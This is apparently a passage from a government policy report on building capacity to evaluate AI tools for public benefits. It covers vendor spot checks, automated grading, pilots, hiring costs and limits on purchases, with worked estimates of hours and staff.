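Suppose a vendor submits results on 1,000 cases and the agency reruns 60 of them, chosen at random. If the vendor misreported 5% of the results, the agency has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should rerun any mismatched case several times before accusing the vendor of misreporting.

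This check can detect false reporting, but not a vendor that honestly reports results from a lucky set of cases. If a tool is right on 90% of claims and the vendor tries it on ten different sets of 200, the best of the ten scores will average about 93%. An agency that reruns claims from the best set will get roughly the same score. Only private cases protect well against this, so a high-tier buyer still needs its own.

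If vendor evidence saved 30 hours on half of the middle-tier cases and 40 hours on half of the high-tier ones, after subtracting the time for spot checks, the government would need five or six fewer people. The vendor will probably add its testing costs to the price. A government can also save nothing if its staff accept reports in formats they can't check, so contracts should require the individual answers as well as the averages.

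### Automating evaluation

AI can already run tests, write variations on a test case, grade answers against a known correct answer, search long records for signs of cheating, and draft reports. These tasks take up much of an evaluator's week.

| Work | Assumed saving | Hours saved a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Running high-tier tests and reading the outputs | 30 of 60 hours per case | 3,600 |
| Reading middle-tier outputs | 15 of 30 hours per case | 4,200 |
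| Quick repeats after model updates | 1 of 2 hours per repeat | 1,500 |
| Testing base models | A quarter of 24,000 hours | 6,000 |
| Building and repairing tests | A quarter of 16,500 hours | 4,100 |
| **Total** | | **19,400** |

That is the work of 16 people, who would cost $5.6 million a year. Having a second model read every run would add about $500,000 a year in computing. Under the earlier assumptions, only 5% of an agent's tokens are new text, and the rest come from rereading its own history. The second model could therefore read a run of 10 million tokens by processing about 500,000. At $10 per million tokens, this would cost $5, compared with $20 for the run itself.

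A model that reviews the runs would also find faults that staff who read only a sample would miss. Hugging Face reports that on two agent benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. Flagging those runs can keep an evaluator from blaming the agent for a failure caused by a broken website.

Automated systems are much weaker at detecting tests that make no sense. On the original airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. An automated system could run that test thousands of times, grade it exactly as instructed and report the 38% without anyone realising the score was meaningless. A grading model may also share blind spots with the model it grades, particularly if the same developer made both.

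The best direct evidence on AI's judgement comes from tests on research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would get 55 or more of the 92 right about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could judge proposals at all. In a November rerun described in Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so general progress in AI hasn't yet fixed this weakness.

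Some of an evaluator's work resembles judging a proposal. Before testing the claims tool, the evaluator has to predict whether a planned test would reveal the errors that matter, with no answer key to check that prediction against. After the test, the evaluator has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. In the example, these two tasks, defining the serious errors and reviewing the evidence, take 65 of the 400 hours.

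Most of the other 335 hours go to work that is easier to check. A past claim usually has a decision that specialists can check, and a log records which files the tool opened. A model that can't tell good safety research from bad may still be very good at finding the 30 claims out of 200 where the tool misread a date. The low TASTE scores therefore support keeping people in charge of the 65 hours, but they are a poor reason to avoid automating the rest. Human experts also disagreed with some of the labels, so some of the models' errors may have been on pairs where the right choice was debatable.

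A government can test fairly cheaply how well a model reviews evaluation reports. It could take 50 old reports, plant a known fault in half of them, such as a test set that the vendor had seen, and count how many faults the model finds and how many it invents. Staff could review the same reports for comparison. Until a model does well on this test, its approval shouldn't replace an independent reviewer's.

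### Hiring and paying evaluators

Hiring is the only option here that could fill the whole gap of 37 people, but the government doesn't need to pay all of them like engineers at an AI company. Keeping the seven engineers and security specialists matters most, because high-tier evaluations slow down sharply when a few of them leave. Paying each of the seven an extra $150,000 a year would cost about $1 million annually, or 3% of the $36 million for staff and computing. If that keeps three people from leaving, it is probably the best value in this section.

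A limited exemption from normal pay rules would be enough to hire seven such people. Obernolte's bill, for example, has 15 special posts, more than twice that number, but they are for the national centre, not for agencies that buy benefits software. If the tests were compulsory, vendors' fees could pay for some of the hiring, as they do in drug review.

Higher pay can also just move people between agencies. If the disability agency hires the tax agency's only security specialist, the government has gained nothing overall. New staff need time to learn the tests, and experienced evaluators have to stop work to teach them, so capacity may fall slightly before it rises. Training existing caseworkers to label claims and read outputs avoids part of this problem, although it takes them away from deciding claims.

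### Buying less, or more slowly

**Small pilots.** An agency can try a tool in one office, with a caseworker checking every recommendation, before it pays for a full evaluation. Suppose each of the 120 high-tier uses starts with a 100-hour pilot test, and agencies drop a quarter of them. The remaining 90 need another 300 hours each. The total falls from 48,000 hours to 39,000, which saves the work of seven or eight people. A pilot also limits the harm from errors. A tool that makes a serious error on 2% of claims affects 200 people in a month of 10,000 claims, but only 10 in a month of 500.

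Relying on pilots fails if they never end. US agencies can exempt a small, short pilot from the minimum practices, so an agency short of evaluators has a reason to keep calling its tool a pilot. A fixed end date and a limit on the number of claims would help prevent this.

After the pilot, the agency can release the tool in stages, extending it to more offices or harder claims only when the results are good enough. This spreads the testing over a longer period and gives evaluators better data at each stage, but saves few hours in total. It is useful mainly when the team expects new staff or a quieter period later in the year.

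A government can reduce its evaluation work by approving fewer products. Suppose it approves ten systems that cover half of its 280 middle-tier uses. The first use of each system takes the full 80 hours to evaluate and the other 130 uses take 25 hours each, so the government needs six fewer people. If agencies also used fewer base models, so that evaluators had 20 releases a year to test instead of 40, it would need ten fewer still. The drawbacks are less choice and less competition, and a specialised office may get a worse tool than it could have bought. More agencies will also have to re-evaluate their uses at the same time when a developer retires a model.

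The strictest option is to bar agencies from starting to use high-tier AI faster than evaluators can test it. Each quarter, the evaluation team would announce how many cases it could take, and agencies would compete for the places. If arrivals doubled, as in the earlier example, the rule would hold back 90 cases in the first year.

Low-tier uses should be exempt from waiting for an evaluation place. Each takes only four hours to evaluate, and making every office wait would make it hard for a government to give its whole workforce access to chatbots. The US AI Action Plan requires agencies to give employees access to advanced language models if their work could benefit, as FedScoop reported when USAi launched.

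Delaying a tool's approval can also harm people. If the claims tool would save 60,000 claimants a year ten days each, holding it back for seven months makes 35,000 people wait ten days longer for their decision, and they may be short of money while they wait. The press is unlikely to report on these people, though it might report on an evaluator who approves a bad tool.

Supporters of a limit can reply that the ten days are only a forecast until somebody tests the tool, and that Colorado's benefits tool didn't deliver the expected savings. The limit also gives agencies that want AI a reason to help pay for evaluators, because without it they can go ahead with untested tools.

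Whether an agency should wait for testing before releasing its tools depends largely on how long a fault would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose one tool in ten is bad, and testing would reliably find it but can't be done for seven months. If the agency would otherwise release all the tools now and test them in seven months, waiting prevents seven months of harm from one bad tool but loses seven months of benefit from nine good ones. Waiting is worthwhile only if a bad tool does more than nine times as much harm each month as a good one does good. If the agency would otherwise never test the tools, and the fault would stay hidden for two years, that threshold falls to less than three times.

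A tool that helps caseworkers find benefit rules would rarely pass either threshold, but one that recommends refusing disability claims might pass both. A wrong refusal can cost somebody months of income, while a faster decision saves days. So the limit makes most sense for high-tier uses where mistakes are hard to see or undo. It also needs outside audits of the risk labels, so that agencies can't avoid it by giving their tools a lower risk label.

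### What adds capacity soonest

The times below are rough estimates for a government that starts now. Limiting purchases comes first because it reduces the work immediately, although it adds no evaluators.

| Option | When it could help | People saved or added in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Limit on high-tier purchases | At once | None, but the queue stops growing |
| Small pilots before full tests | Within weeks | 7 to 8 |
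| Vendor evidence with spot checks | Within weeks, if contracts already require it | 5 to 6 |
| Automating routine work | 2 to 6 months | 16 |
| Reusing other agencies' system tests | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 4 |
| Outside firms to build tests | 3 to 20 months | 7 |
| Fewer products | 6 to 12 months, as contracts end | 16 |
| Hiring | 6 months to 2 years | Up to 37 |
| NIST's platform or a federal clearinghouse | Probably years | Little beyond base models |

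Most of the fast options add little capacity, so the government should start hiring at the same time as it introduces them. It should be particularly careful with automation, because setting it up takes time from the few engineers who run the high-tier tests. If two of the seven spent three months on it, they would give up about 750 productive hours, enough to cover the engineering and security work for 11 or 12 high-tier cases. That is worthwhile if the automation works, but a government with only two such engineers may need to borrow another first.
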